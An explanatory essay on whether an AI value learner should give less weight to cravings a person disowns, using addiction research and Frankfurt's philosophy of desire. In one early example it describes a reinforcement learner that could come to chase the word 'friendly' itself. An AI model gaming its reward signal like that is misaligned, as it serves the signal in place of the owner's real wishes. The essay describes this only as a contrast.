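# Should a value learner discount cravings a person disowns? Addiction and compulsion as test cases

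## What does it mean to disown a craving?

People sometimes act on desires they would rather not act on. Suppose Mara smokes every day, although she knows that smoking damages the lungs and tells her friends she wants to quit. She asks a software assistant to do her household shopping, and it has to decide whether to include cigarettes in the weekly order. Her purchases and her words are both evidence of what she wants, but an assistant that learns from her purchases will infer that she wants cigarettes, while one that learns from her words will infer that she doesn't.

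A craving is a strong desire for a substance or activity, whether or not the person approves of it. A disowned craving is one the person does not want to act on. Philosophers have long used such cravings to ask what it means to act against one's own will, and economists argue about whether people who keep buying an addictive good are better off for it. Designers of AI systems now face the same problem in practice, because many of these systems learn what to do from what people choose and say.

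### Learning what a person wants

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants or values from evidence and uses the result to guide its actions. The idea grew out of a worry about giving machines instructions. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares points out that a very capable machine would act as its program dictates, and that the program might fit its makers' intentions badly, so he discusses ways to build a system that learns what to value. *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion post on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of an owner who keeps describing a machine's actions as "friendly". A reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, might come to seek out the word itself, while a value learner would treat the word as evidence of what the owner values. Mara's purchases and her complaints about smoking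 are both evidence in this sense.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Ng and Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the program starts from known behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This requires a model of how people choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual model, in which people maximise the reward they expect over time but their choices look partly random to an observer. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety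 and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Few drivers disown their routes, but the same method applied to Mara's evenings would give smoking a high reward whether or not she disowns it.

A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or responses by how much the evidence suggests a person wants them. Conversation has no built-in score comparable to winning a game, so chatbot developers have to construct the reward from human data, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) emphasise in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Lambert (2025) sets out the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. If two answers differ in score by d, the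 predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is one half when the scores are equal and about 0.9 when they differ by 2.2. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this separation between learning what to achieve, from a user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it.

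The two methods are closely related. Lambert thinks they address the same broad problem but implement it entirely differently. They also share a weakness in Mara's case. Suppose she runs out of cigarettes at nine in the evening and asks a chatbot for help. One reply gives directions to a shop that is still open, and the other suggests waiting for the urge to pass. If she picks the directions nine times in ten, the formula scores them 2.2 points higher than the suggestion to wait, but that difference doesn't measure what she thinks of her own choice.

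Part of the difficulty is general, because one act can fit many different wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. The problem is worse in the formal setting, where a reward function that gives zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal. Prior knowledge about the shopper can narrow the options. If he hates anchovies, he probably made a mistake.

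Smoking adds a difficulty that more purchase data may not resolve. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone much like Mara, who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets the habit. They note that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) similarly argues that naive inverse reinforcement learning can badly mislead an analyst about the goals of people whose deliberate planning incurs a penalty for self-control.

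A value learner shouldn't simply believe Mara's words over her purchases, though. She might say "I want to quit" because she plans to, fears cancer, wants to please whoever is asking, or rejects the craving itself. Only the last is disowning, and it needs a more exact description.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The description comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Teaching notes from Pomona College introduce the essay with a student's question about the familiar view that people are free if nothing prevents them from doing what they want. The student asks about a smoker whom nothing prevents from smoking, but who wishes she did not want to.

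Frankfurt begins by sorting desires into levels. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. Mara's desire for a cigarette is one, as is any desire she has to leave the packet shut. He uses "want" broadly, so a person can want something without knowing it, or while sincerely believing that she does not. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire.

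A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, the desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew how their craving felt. The doctor wants to have the craving but does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly make sure he could not. He therefore has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition that it move him to act.

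For this reason, disowning is defined in terms of volitions. To disown her craving, Mara has to want something else to move her when she acts. She need not wish the craving gone. She might not mind an occasional pang, and might even be a little fond of it, so long as it does not determine what she does.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. All of them have the same physical addiction, and none of them can resist it.

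Frankfurt's *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything he thinks might help, but he fails every time. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain. In Frankfurt's account, taking sides makes that wish more truly his own and withdraws him from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his. If he takes it, he acts against his will. But Frankfurt also holds that both desires belong to the addict, and that whichever wins, he does something he himself wants to do. A value learner that treated the craving as mere noise in the data would go further than Frankfurt does.

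The *wanton addict* never considers whether he wants his craving to move him. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's term for a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He includes animals and very young children, and thinks adults can act wantonly too. The wanton addict may be clever about getting the drug, and he may also have a competing desire to refrain, perhaps through conditioning. But he doesn't care which desire he acts on, so neither outcome is a win or a loss for him.

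The *willing addict* is "altogether delighted with his condition". If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt also holds that the man takes the drug freely, since he wants the craving to move him, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it. The willing addict endorses his craving, which is the opposite of disowning it. To endorse a desire is to approve, on consideration, of acting on it.

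The words "on consideration" add a condition that Frankfurt did not impose. In a footnote, he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and he places no restriction on their basis. They need not be moral judgements. Mara could disown her craving because she thinks smoking is wrong, because it bores her, or because she dislikes the smell on her coat.

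Real people are also harder to classify than the three addicts, as Frankfurt acknowledges. Second-order desires can conflict, and people can deceive themselves about them. Mara might want to be a non-smoker on Monday morning but enjoy being a smoker at a party on Friday. If she never resolves this conflict, she has no second-order volition about smoking, and she neither disowns her craving nor endorses it. A value learner that classified every craving as either disowned or endorsed would misdescribe her.

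Frankfurt wanted to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures and what free will consists in. He was not writing about welfare or how to measure desires. He stipulates what each addict wants, which an outside observer cannot do. He comes closest to discussing welfare when he explains that free will is worth having because it satisfies second-order desires, which are frustrated without it. On that view, Mara loses something when a craving she disowns moves her to smoke. It does not follow that the cigarette does her any less good. Watson also objects that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority.

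### What disowning is easily confused with

Several other states look like disowning from the outside and often occur with it. Separating them matters because each would give a value learner a different reason for caution.

Regret is a judgement about an act already done. A dinner guest may drink a fourth glass of wine with no reservations about wanting it, then regret it the next morning. He did not disown the desire when he had it. Mara might resent her craving as she lights up, yet give the cigarette no thought the next day. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preferences about which motives should govern action as a separate layer that exists at the same time as short-term wants. They also review evidence that people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, so a choice may change the person who later judges it. Regret that returns every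 morning is still some evidence of disowning, particularly if Mara can predict it the night before.

Conflict between desires is much more common than disowning. If Mara wants a cigarette and also wants to stay at a restaurant table where nobody may smoke, she has to give something up, but she may be content to have both desires. A value learner can handle this conflict by comparing how strong the two desires are. Even a conflict about the drug itself need not involve disowning. The wanton addict both craves the drug and is averse to it, but hasn't sided against the craving, as someone who disowns it has.

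Disowning a desire is different from believing it is harmful, and either can occur without the other. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it barely affects his health. That smoker accepts his desire but has a fact wrong, so the obvious first step is to tell him. Telling Mara would achieve nothing because she already knows. Other people know the risks and still endorse the desire, like a retired man who has thought about what his pipe may do to him and means to keep it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) objects to aligning AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, partly because people have preferences for things that harm them. That objection applies to both the pipe smoker and Mara, whereas an objection based on disowning applies only to Mara, and only if she really does disown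 the craving.

Being unable to stop is probably the state people most readily confuse with disowning a craving, because the unwilling addict does both. The willing addict cannot stop either, but he does not disown his craving. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, describes both men as lacking control over their actions but differing in whether those actions express their selves. A person can also disown a craving and be able to stop. Heyman (2017) discusses addicts who do not want to desire drugs and who succeed in ceasing to crave them. So learning whether Mara could stop tonight if she tried does not settle what she wants her craving to do.

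If Mara does disown her craving in the exact sense, should a value learner down-weight it, that is, give it less weight in its model of what she values? She still wants the cigarette, and smoking it may bring her real relief. If the craving should count for less, we still have to decide by how much and in what form. The system might reduce the craving's weight, ignore the craving altogether, or give separate weight to her wish not to act on it. It would also need a way to tell that she disowns the craving. Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug every time, so their consumption records might look the same, though only one of them is fighting the addiction.

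## Do real addictions and compulsions fit the picture of the unwilling addict?

Frankfurt stipulated that none of his three addicts can resist the drug. If real addicts were like that, they would take the drug whatever they valued, so their drug use would be very little evidence of their values. Mara's smoking could have other explanations, though, and each would make it evidence of something different. She might smoke by habit, without thinking about what the cigarette will do for her. She might smoke because it calms her, in which case her purchases are partly evidence that she wants to be calm. Or the sight of the packet might trigger a desire out of proportion to any pleasure she gets from smoking. Addiction scientists have defended versions of all these explanations and still disagree about which matters most.

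### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, defend a theory they first proposed in 1993, that repeated drug use can make people "want" a drug more without making them "like" it more. "Liking" is the pleasure of taking the drug. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is a pull towards the drug that cues such as a lighter or a familiar pub can set off. They attribute this pull to brain circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists once took to be the source of pleasure. On their theory, repeated bouts of drug use make these circuits overreact to drug cues in vulnerable people, and the change can last for years after they stop. This could explain why people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. Such relapses are harder to explain on the view most researchers held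 for much of the twentieth century, that people start taking drugs for pleasure and carry on to avoid withdrawal.

The clearest separation of wanting from liking comes from an experiment with rats and an electrified rod that gives mildly painful shocks. A rat normally touches the rod once or twice and then avoids it. The experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region that can activate the "wanting" circuits, whenever certain rats encountered the rod. Those rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge report that the stimulation did not make anything more pleasant and that the shocks still hurt. Naive inverse reinforcement learning applied to these rats would assign positive reward to the shocks.

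Evidence from people is less dramatic. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce pleasure or any detectable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

If the theory is right, how often Mara chooses cigarettes may overstate how much she enjoys them. Economists have built a model in which cues can lead people to choose drugs by mistake. But Mara may still enjoy cigarettes a lot. In a ten-year study, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. A person can also "want" a drug more than they "like" it without disowning the craving. Frankfurt's willing addict could have the same overreactive circuits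 and be delighted with them.

### Habit or choice

According to habit theory, repetition lets a cue trigger drug-seeking directly, without any expectation of what the drug will be like. Robinson and Berridge retell an example in which a man told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking as he spoke. He had so often lit a cigarette after eating that he did it without noticing. Because this behavior comes from past repetition, it is only weak evidence of what he wants now.

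Researchers test for habit with a method called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for a drug or food. The researchers then make the reward less attractive, for example by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but switch off the reward, so the rat cannot learn anything new by pressing. If it presses less than a rat whose reward kept its value, it must have been pressing because it expected a reward it wanted, and researchers call its behaviour goal-directed. If it presses just as much, they call the behaviour a habit.

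Hogarth (2020) reviewed the results in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*. The best evidence for habit theory is a set of four animal studies in which devaluation reduced the animals' work for food but not their work for a drug. However, animals generally show such habits only when they have a single lever to press. When they have two levers for two rewards, which is closer to the situation of a person with other things to do, their drug-seeking stays goal-directed. Hogarth also found eleven tests on human drug users, eight of which gave no sign that the users were especially prone to habit. In the other three, the heavier or dependent users had also learned less about how the task worked, so Hogarth suspects that they had stopped paying attention.

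The eight negative results are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers have found it extremely difficult to train people into habits in the laboratory at all, as the philosopher Hanna Pickard mentions in her own case against habit theory. *Craving for drugs* (Pickard, 2024) relies more on the observation that getting drugs, especially illegal ones, takes planning and flexibility. Mara may reach for the packet on her desk out of habit, but a trip to find an open shop at nine in the evening is hard to explain that way.

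Hogarth's own view is that bad moods raise the value people expect from a drug, and that they then choose it deliberately. In one experiment, smokers chose between earning points for tobacco and points for food. The experimenters let them smoke until they had had enough, then put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one. Smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as expected after smoking, but those whose mood got worse chose it more. If Mara smokes mainly after bad days, a value learner could reasonably infer that she wants relief, and cigarettes are only one way to get it.

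Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, accept that habits contribute to addiction but deny that they amount to compulsions, partly because people can reflect on their habits and change them. Ersche (2024), defending habit theory in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that habit theorists never thought all drug use was habitual. Someone may use a drug out of habit in familiar surroundings and deliberately when an unexpected chance comes up. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continue the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. It seems likely that drug use mixes habit and choice, in which case some of Mara's cigarettes would be better evidence of what she wants than others.

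### Are cravings irresistible?

Pickard quotes a nineteenth-century description of drinkers who said they would walk past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Carl Hart, a psychologist at Columbia University, tested whether regular cocaine users behave like this. *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart, 2000) reports an experiment in which six experienced cocaine smokers stayed in a hospital. In each session they smoked a sample dose and then chose five times between that dose and a $5 voucher for either money or merchandise. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less often when the alternative was money. In WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction* (2013), Hart recalls a bookseller who smoked crack four or five times a week but calmly turned down a second hit because he preferred the five dollars.

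A later experiment by Hart's group, reported in *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans* (Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues, 2012), varied the payment. Thirteen male methamphetamine users sampled methamphetamine, a related amphetamine or a placebo. The next day, each man made ten choices between a tenth of that dose and a tenth of a sum of money. The seven men offered $5 chose the drug 41 per cent of the time, and the six offered $20 chose it 17 per cent. *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts*, Tierney's newspaper profile of Hart, suggests that every user took the money at $20, but the published figure contradicts this.

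These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that regular users cannot turn down a drug, but they are much less informative about unwilling addicts. Only three of the 13 methamphetamine users were dependent on the drug, and none was seeking treatment. Hart's cocaine study excluded people seeking treatment because the researchers thought it unethical to give cocaine to anyone who had expressed an interest in quitting. The participants may therefore have been closer to Frankfurt's willing or wanton addicts.

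Better evidence about people who want to stop comes from treatment and recovery. In contingency management, which Pickard describes as highly effective, patients earn vouchers, prizes or paid work by staying off drugs. Pickard also reports that most people who meet the criteria for a substance use disorder eventually come to see themselves as recovered. Heinz and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of alcohol-dependent patients quit or cut down drastically without professional help. The best-known case is the US soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins followed them up after the war and found that most did not become addicted again at home, where their surroundings and the supply of heroin were very different.

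Pickard adds an argument from the nature of desire. Imagine a man with an alcohol disorder who is about to drink a glass of vodka when a friend convinces him that it contains poison instead. He still craves vodka, but unless he wants to die he will put the glass down. If the friend says there is only a small chance of poison, he may drink. His behaviour depends on what he believes as well as on what he craves, so the craving alone cannot make him drink. Pickard concedes that he will probably find another bar. If people can resist each craving, we still need to explain why most of those who try to give up a drug relapse at some point.

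Pickard takes an explanation from Sripada, who argues that self-control is fallible and that addiction requires people to use it very often. Suppose, for illustration, that Mara has ten cravings a day and a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. She has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a day without smoking, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a month.

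Burdman, in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, likewise argues that addictive desires differ from others in how stubbornly they return. Burdman notes that people with addictions rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale when researchers ask how strong they are. But experiences and judgements that would put most people off hardly weaken the desire. In 2022, contaminated cocaine killed 24 people in Buenos Aires and put another 70 in hospital in critical condition. Three survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge because they had used what was left of the same batch. Burdman assumes that these three were addicted, since little is known about them.

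Robinson and Berridge would still call some addictions compulsive. They compare the urge to the hunger of a starving person, who may refuse food several times but will probably not refuse it every time. On this view, a "motivational compulsion" distorts a person's choices rather than bypassing them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict fits this evidence if we amend the description slightly, so that he can resist any particular craving but is unlikely to resist all of them. If so, a relapse is poor evidence that he has stopped disowning the craving, because he may have turned the drug down many times that week.

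### Which drug cravings do people disown?

Pickard thinks people crave drugs for different reasons and distinguishes three varieties of craving. She does not sort these by whether people disown them, but the testimony she quotes gives some indication of whether they do.

Pickard calls the kind of craving that Robinson and Berridge describe "cue-induced craving". A person who has it may have no purpose in taking the drug, and may be unable to make sense of wanting it. The Danish writer Tove Ditlevsen, who was recovering from opioid addiction, described a longing for pills when she saw a lit pharmacy window. She compared it to an embryo growing inside her "even though you want nothing to do with it". People seem most likely to disown this kind of craving, since they can find nothing to say in its favour.

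Goal-focused craving is a desire for what the drug does, such as easing pain or making company more enjoyable. People learn it from experience. Pickard describes patients who become dependent on opioids in hospital, go home, and mistake their withdrawal for flu. They feel dreadful but do not crave opioids, because they have not learned that opioids would help. Whether people disown a goal-focused craving probably depends on how they feel about using the drug to reach the goal. A man might hate wanting heroin and still fully endorse his wish to be free of pain. A value learner that ignored his craving would lose evidence about the pain.

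In attachment-based craving, the drug matters to the person much as a friend or lover does, or has become part of who they are. Pickard cites an ethnography of homeless drug users in which men liked to say that heroin was their "old lady" and that they had been faithful to her for over twenty years. These men don't seem to disown the desire. But the attachment can outlast the drug use. The memoirist Caroline Knapp compared the pull of alcohol after quitting to that of a bad lover one has left. Someone in that position may disown the craving and still feel tenderly towards it.

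Pickard allows that these varieties overlap, and one person can have all of them. Mara might crave a cigarette when she passes a tobacco shop, after an argument at work, and on the balcony with a friend she has smoked with since school. She could disown the craving outside the shop and endorse the one on the balcony. A value learner that gave "Mara's desire to smoke" a single weight would then be wrong at least some of the time.

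### Compulsions outside addiction

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have recurring, distressing thoughts, such as that they are dirty or might hurt a child, and perform rituals such as washing or checking to relieve the distress. Their urges are usually what clinicians call ego-dystonic, meaning that the person experiences them as alien or contrary to their aims. Urges that fit a person's aims are called ego-syntonic. Heinz and colleagues describe a patient with the disorder, alcohol dependence and a gambling problem who could easily tell the three kinds of urge apart. He could put off his rituals only briefly because the distress was so great. His craving for alcohol came unexpectedly when something reminded him of drink, and his craving to gamble usually came at six in the evening, when he used to be able to gamble online.

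A person who washes her hands for an hour may get no pleasure from it and think it senseless, but stopping her would leave her frightened. So even a thoroughly disowned urge can be evidence of a need that matters. But acting on an urge for relief doesn't show that the person disowns it. As Ersche points out, chronic opioid users also take the drug for relief, while people who hoard compulsively find it rewarding.

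Some people with Parkinson's disease develop urges to gamble, shop or binge on food after they start taking medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of patients on these medicines may have strong new urges, which only sometimes become behavioural addictions. Without medication, people with Parkinson's are less likely than others to have such addictions, so the medicines are a plausible cause. A patient doesn't necessarily disown an urge because a medicine caused it. One patient may be horrified to find himself at a casino, while another enjoys it and defends it for as long as he takes the medicine. In the second case, a value learner might have to decide whether to rely on the patient's attitude during treatment or before it.

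Anorexia nervosa is harder still for a rule based on disowning. People with this eating disorder restrict their food until their weight is dangerously low. Many value thinness or the feeling of control, and some regard the illness as part of who they are. Clinicians therefore often describe it as ego-syntonic, although patients can be deeply ambivalent and may come to disown the drive as they recover. A value learner that discounted only disowned desires would not discount an endorsed drive to starve. Protecting such a patient would have to be justified on other grounds, such as the danger to her life or the effect of starvation on her judgement.

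The table below compares these cases. Its entries on disowning are rough generalisations, and those for drug cravings are inferred from the testimony Pickard collects.

| Case | What drives the act | Usually disowned? | What acting on it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-induced drug craving | "Wanting" set off by drug cues | Probably | Pleasure or neither |
| Goal-focused drug craving | The expected effect of the drug | Varies | Pleasure or relief |
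| Attachment-based drug craving | A bond with the drug, or an identity as a user | Probably not, at least before quitting | Pleasure or relief |
| Washing or checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder | Distress caused by obsessive thoughts | Yes | Relief |
| Gambling brought on by Parkinson's medicines | "Wanting" heightened by the medicine | Varies | Pleasure or neither |
| Food restriction in anorexia nervosa | The value placed on thinness or control | Often not | Often relief |

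## Does disowning a craving make its satisfaction matter less?

Suppose the assistant knew for certain that Mara disowns her craving. It would still need a reason to give the craving less weight when it plans her shopping. One natural argument runs as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends on what she wants.
2. Some of her wants are not her own, in the sense that matters for what is good for her.
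3. If she disowns a want, it is not her own in that sense.
4. So satisfying a craving she disowns does less for her than satisfying an equally strong craving she does not disown.

The argument is only about the good of getting what she craves, not about costs such as damage to her lungs, which an assistant should count whatever she thinks of her craving. It also goes further than Frankfurt, who wanted to know when a person's will is free. People can benefit from things they do not freely do. A child whose father makes him wear a coat is warmer even though he did not choose to wear it. So anyone who borrows Frankfurt's idea of a desire that is not one's own has to show that it matters for welfare as well as for freedom.

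### Which wants bear on a person's good?

The first premise comes from the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which in its simplest form holds that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood (2019) defends a version of it in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. He thinks the best reason to accept the theory is Peter Railton's idea that nothing can be good for a person if she is completely indifferent to it. Hedonists disagree because they think that only pleasure and pain matter, so they consider Mara's disowning irrelevant unless it makes the cigarette less pleasant. But the argument requires only that wants matter to some extent, which many philosophers who reject the pure theory accept.

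But counting every want equally gives strange results. Derek Parfit imagined someone who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The injection would give you no pleasure, and the desire would not hurt unless you left it unmet for an hour, when it would become extremely painful. You would have plenty of the drug, so you would satisfy the desire every day for the rest of your life. If each satisfied desire adds to your good, this person has done you a great favour, which Parfit found implausible. He suggested counting only global preferences, which are about a large part of one's life or the whole of it. You would presumably prefer a life without the injections, even if it contained fewer satisfied desires.

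A person can have a global preference against an addiction without disowning the craving. Mara might prefer a life without cigarettes because it would probably be longer, and never have asked herself which of her desires she wants to act on. Parfit also doesn't say what his addict thinks of the desire. His example gives us reason to think that some strong desires count for little, but the explanation need not be that the person disowns them.

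### Why should one desire have authority over another?

Frankfurt argues that a person makes a desire more truly her own by siding with it. In "Free Agency", Watson asks why siding with a desire should have this power, since a second-order volition is just another desire in the conflict. Mara craves a cigarette, wants not to smoke, and wants her wish not to smoke to win. If this last desire has authority just because it is about another desire, a further desire about that one should have even more. She might also not care which of her second-order desires wins, in which case she would be a wanton with respect to those desires.

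Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, because a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask at any higher level. Watson thinks that this reply either stops the series arbitrarily or gives up the theory. If commitment is enough to settle which desires are a person's own, the levels are unnecessary, and Mara could commit herself directly to not smoking without considering her desires at all. In later essays, Frankfurt asked for wholeheartedness, which the philosopher Greenspan explains as the resolution of any conflict at the upper level. This better explains what it takes to settle on a side, but people can be wholehearted about a mistake, so it doesn't explain why the side a person takes should determine what is good for her.

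Watson instead gives authority to what a person values. Her values are the ends and principles she would say make up a good life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He admits that most people don't have such an orderly set of values. But a person can desire something she doesn't value at all. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, yet see no value in doing it, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson argues that values have a special status because a person can't reject all of them at once. She needs some of her values to judge the others by, whereas she can reject a craving and still have her values to judge it by.

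If Watson is right, the assistant should find out whether Mara thinks smoking is worth doing, which is a separate question from what she thinks of her craving. People value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. One of his examples is smoking after a fine meal, which looks senseless to anyone who has never craved tobacco. Valuing such an activity partly means believing that you would lose something if the appetite disappeared. A contented pipe smoker would be sorry to lose his appetite for tobacco. Mara might be glad to lose the craving she feels outside the tobacco shop but miss the one she feels on the balcony with her friend.

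Watson also contrasts two men who avoid sex. The first is a celibate who sees some value in sex but expects a life of abstinence to fulfil him more, so he thinks he is giving something up. The second believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He thinks he loses nothing by abstaining, because he never saw any reason to act on them.

People who disown cravings seem to divide in a similar way. Greenspan, a former smoker, recalls that she minded the ill effects of smoking but not the desire to smoke, which she would have been content to keep if she could have dropped the habit. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, distinguishes an unwilling addict who finds the drug desirable but not worth the consequences from a "doubly unwilling" addict who also finds the desire itself unreasonable. Neither wants to act on the craving, so both disown it.

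A value learner that ignored this distinction could count the same harm twice. If Mara disowns her craving only because smoking damages her lungs, an assistant that already counts that damage has no further reason to give the craving less weight. But if she is doubly unwilling, she has an objection to the craving that is separate from the harm to her health.

### Appeal without approval

Heathwood also thinks that some wants count for nothing, but he excludes different ones. He distinguishes two senses of "desire" and argues that only the sense in which people want what genuinely attracts them bears on well-being. In the other, behavioural sense, wanting something is being disposed to try to get it, so people want whatever they voluntarily do. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a walk in the country but spends the afternoon cheering up a depressed acquaintance. Gosling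 chose the visit, so he wanted it most in the behavioural sense, but only the walk appealed to him.

Warren Quinn's Radio Man has a merely behavioural desire to turn on any radio he finds turned off. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* explains that he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. Turning on a radio hardly seems to make him better off. Heathwood suspects that Parfit's addict is similar, in which case the injections do him no good. But if the drug appeals to the addict and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks the addiction benefits him "even if the addict wishes not to have the addiction". Heathwood compares this to introducing a friend to a new food that the friend comes to love.

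That is a flat denial that disowning matters in itself. Heathwood gives an example close to Mara's situation. A smoker resolves to quit, craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month, and never gives in. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he would say that he had a rough month. Heathwood attributes this to the fact that cigarettes strongly attracted him and abstaining did not. In a variation, the man dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm at the end of the month, before quitting could do him any good. Heathwood concludes that he would have been better off smoking.

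Someone who thinks disowning matters can accept this conclusion. A month of intense craving is miserable, and that alone could explain why the month was bad, whatever the missed cigarettes were worth. Heathwood also allows disowning to matter indirectly. He grants that people who act against values they care about may feel guilt or revulsion, which he counts as a real desire not to have done what they did. If Mara is disgusted with herself whenever she lights up, smoking satisfies one real desire and frustrates another, so the cigarette does her less good overall even though her craving still counts in full.

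It is not always obvious whether a craving involves attraction. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they considered worthless look a lot like Radio Man. A smoker who sees a lighter may instead find the idea of a cigarette intensely appealing for a minute, then get little out of smoking it. Heathwood's theory seems to count that appeal for as long as it lasts. Dill and Holton (2014) argue in *The Addict in Us all* that addictive desires produced by cues like this differ from many ordinary desires in how people acquire them and how strong they are, but not in their nature. A rule that gave these desires no weight because of how they work would therefore also apply to many everyday temptations.

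### The liberal account of addiction

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend a "liberal" account of addiction, which holds that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites. They say we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying these desires, or whether addicts act autonomously (govern their own actions) when they take drugs. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013) quote these claims in *Pleasure and Addiction* before criticising the account. Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, accepts that addicts may have poor self-control but regards this as part of the human condition, not a disease.

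They argue that sugar and gambling also change the brain, yet we do not conclude that everyone who regularly eats sugar has a brain disease. They also distrust what addicts say about themselves. Because so many people disapprove of taking drugs for pleasure, an addict has good reason to say that a craving overpowered her, and may come to believe it. Kennett and colleagues mention Theodore Dalrymple, who noticed as a psychiatrist that drug users talked to him about suffering and to each other about pleasure. If that is typical, some addicts who seem to disown their cravings are trying to avoid blame.

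Kennett and colleagues interviewed 69 people who were dependent on opioids or alcohol, and told them that they were philosophers, not clinicians. The interviewees talked freely about pleasure. "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it," said one. Some ranked pleasure as their highest value and thought that drugs were ruining their chances of a pleasant life, but still could not stop. Others had enjoyed the drug at first but now described taking it as a chore, and others could not remember ever enjoying it. The interviewers contrast these last two groups with a dieter who gives in to chocolate. The dieter wants and likes the chocolate, and only her judgement counts against eating it. Many of these users neither liked the drug nor valued taking it, but they still wanted it.

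The interviews are self-reports too, so they cannot fully rebut the view that stigma distorts self-reports. But people who were only trying to avoid blame would probably not have praised the drug so warmly. Kennett and colleagues add that someone who tells her doctor one thing and her friends another may simply be ambivalent, and that friends who use drugs exert pressure too. Even if we don't know whether an addict values anything more than the drug, we can't conclude that she doesn't. The liberal account gives the assistant a reason to start by giving the craving full weight, but it leaves open what evidence about Mara in particular might show.

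### Desires that people are wrong to disown

*The True Self* (The Dish, 2011) quotes the philosopher Joshua Knobe on Mark Pierpont, an "ex-gay" preacher who fought his own desire for men. Pierpont seems to have disowned that desire as thoroughly as anyone disowns a craving. If disowning a desire made satisfying it matter less, a loving relationship with a man would have been less good for Pierpont than for someone who felt no shame. It seems far more likely that his beliefs were keeping him from something very good, and a value learner that gave his desire less weight would have helped keep him from it.

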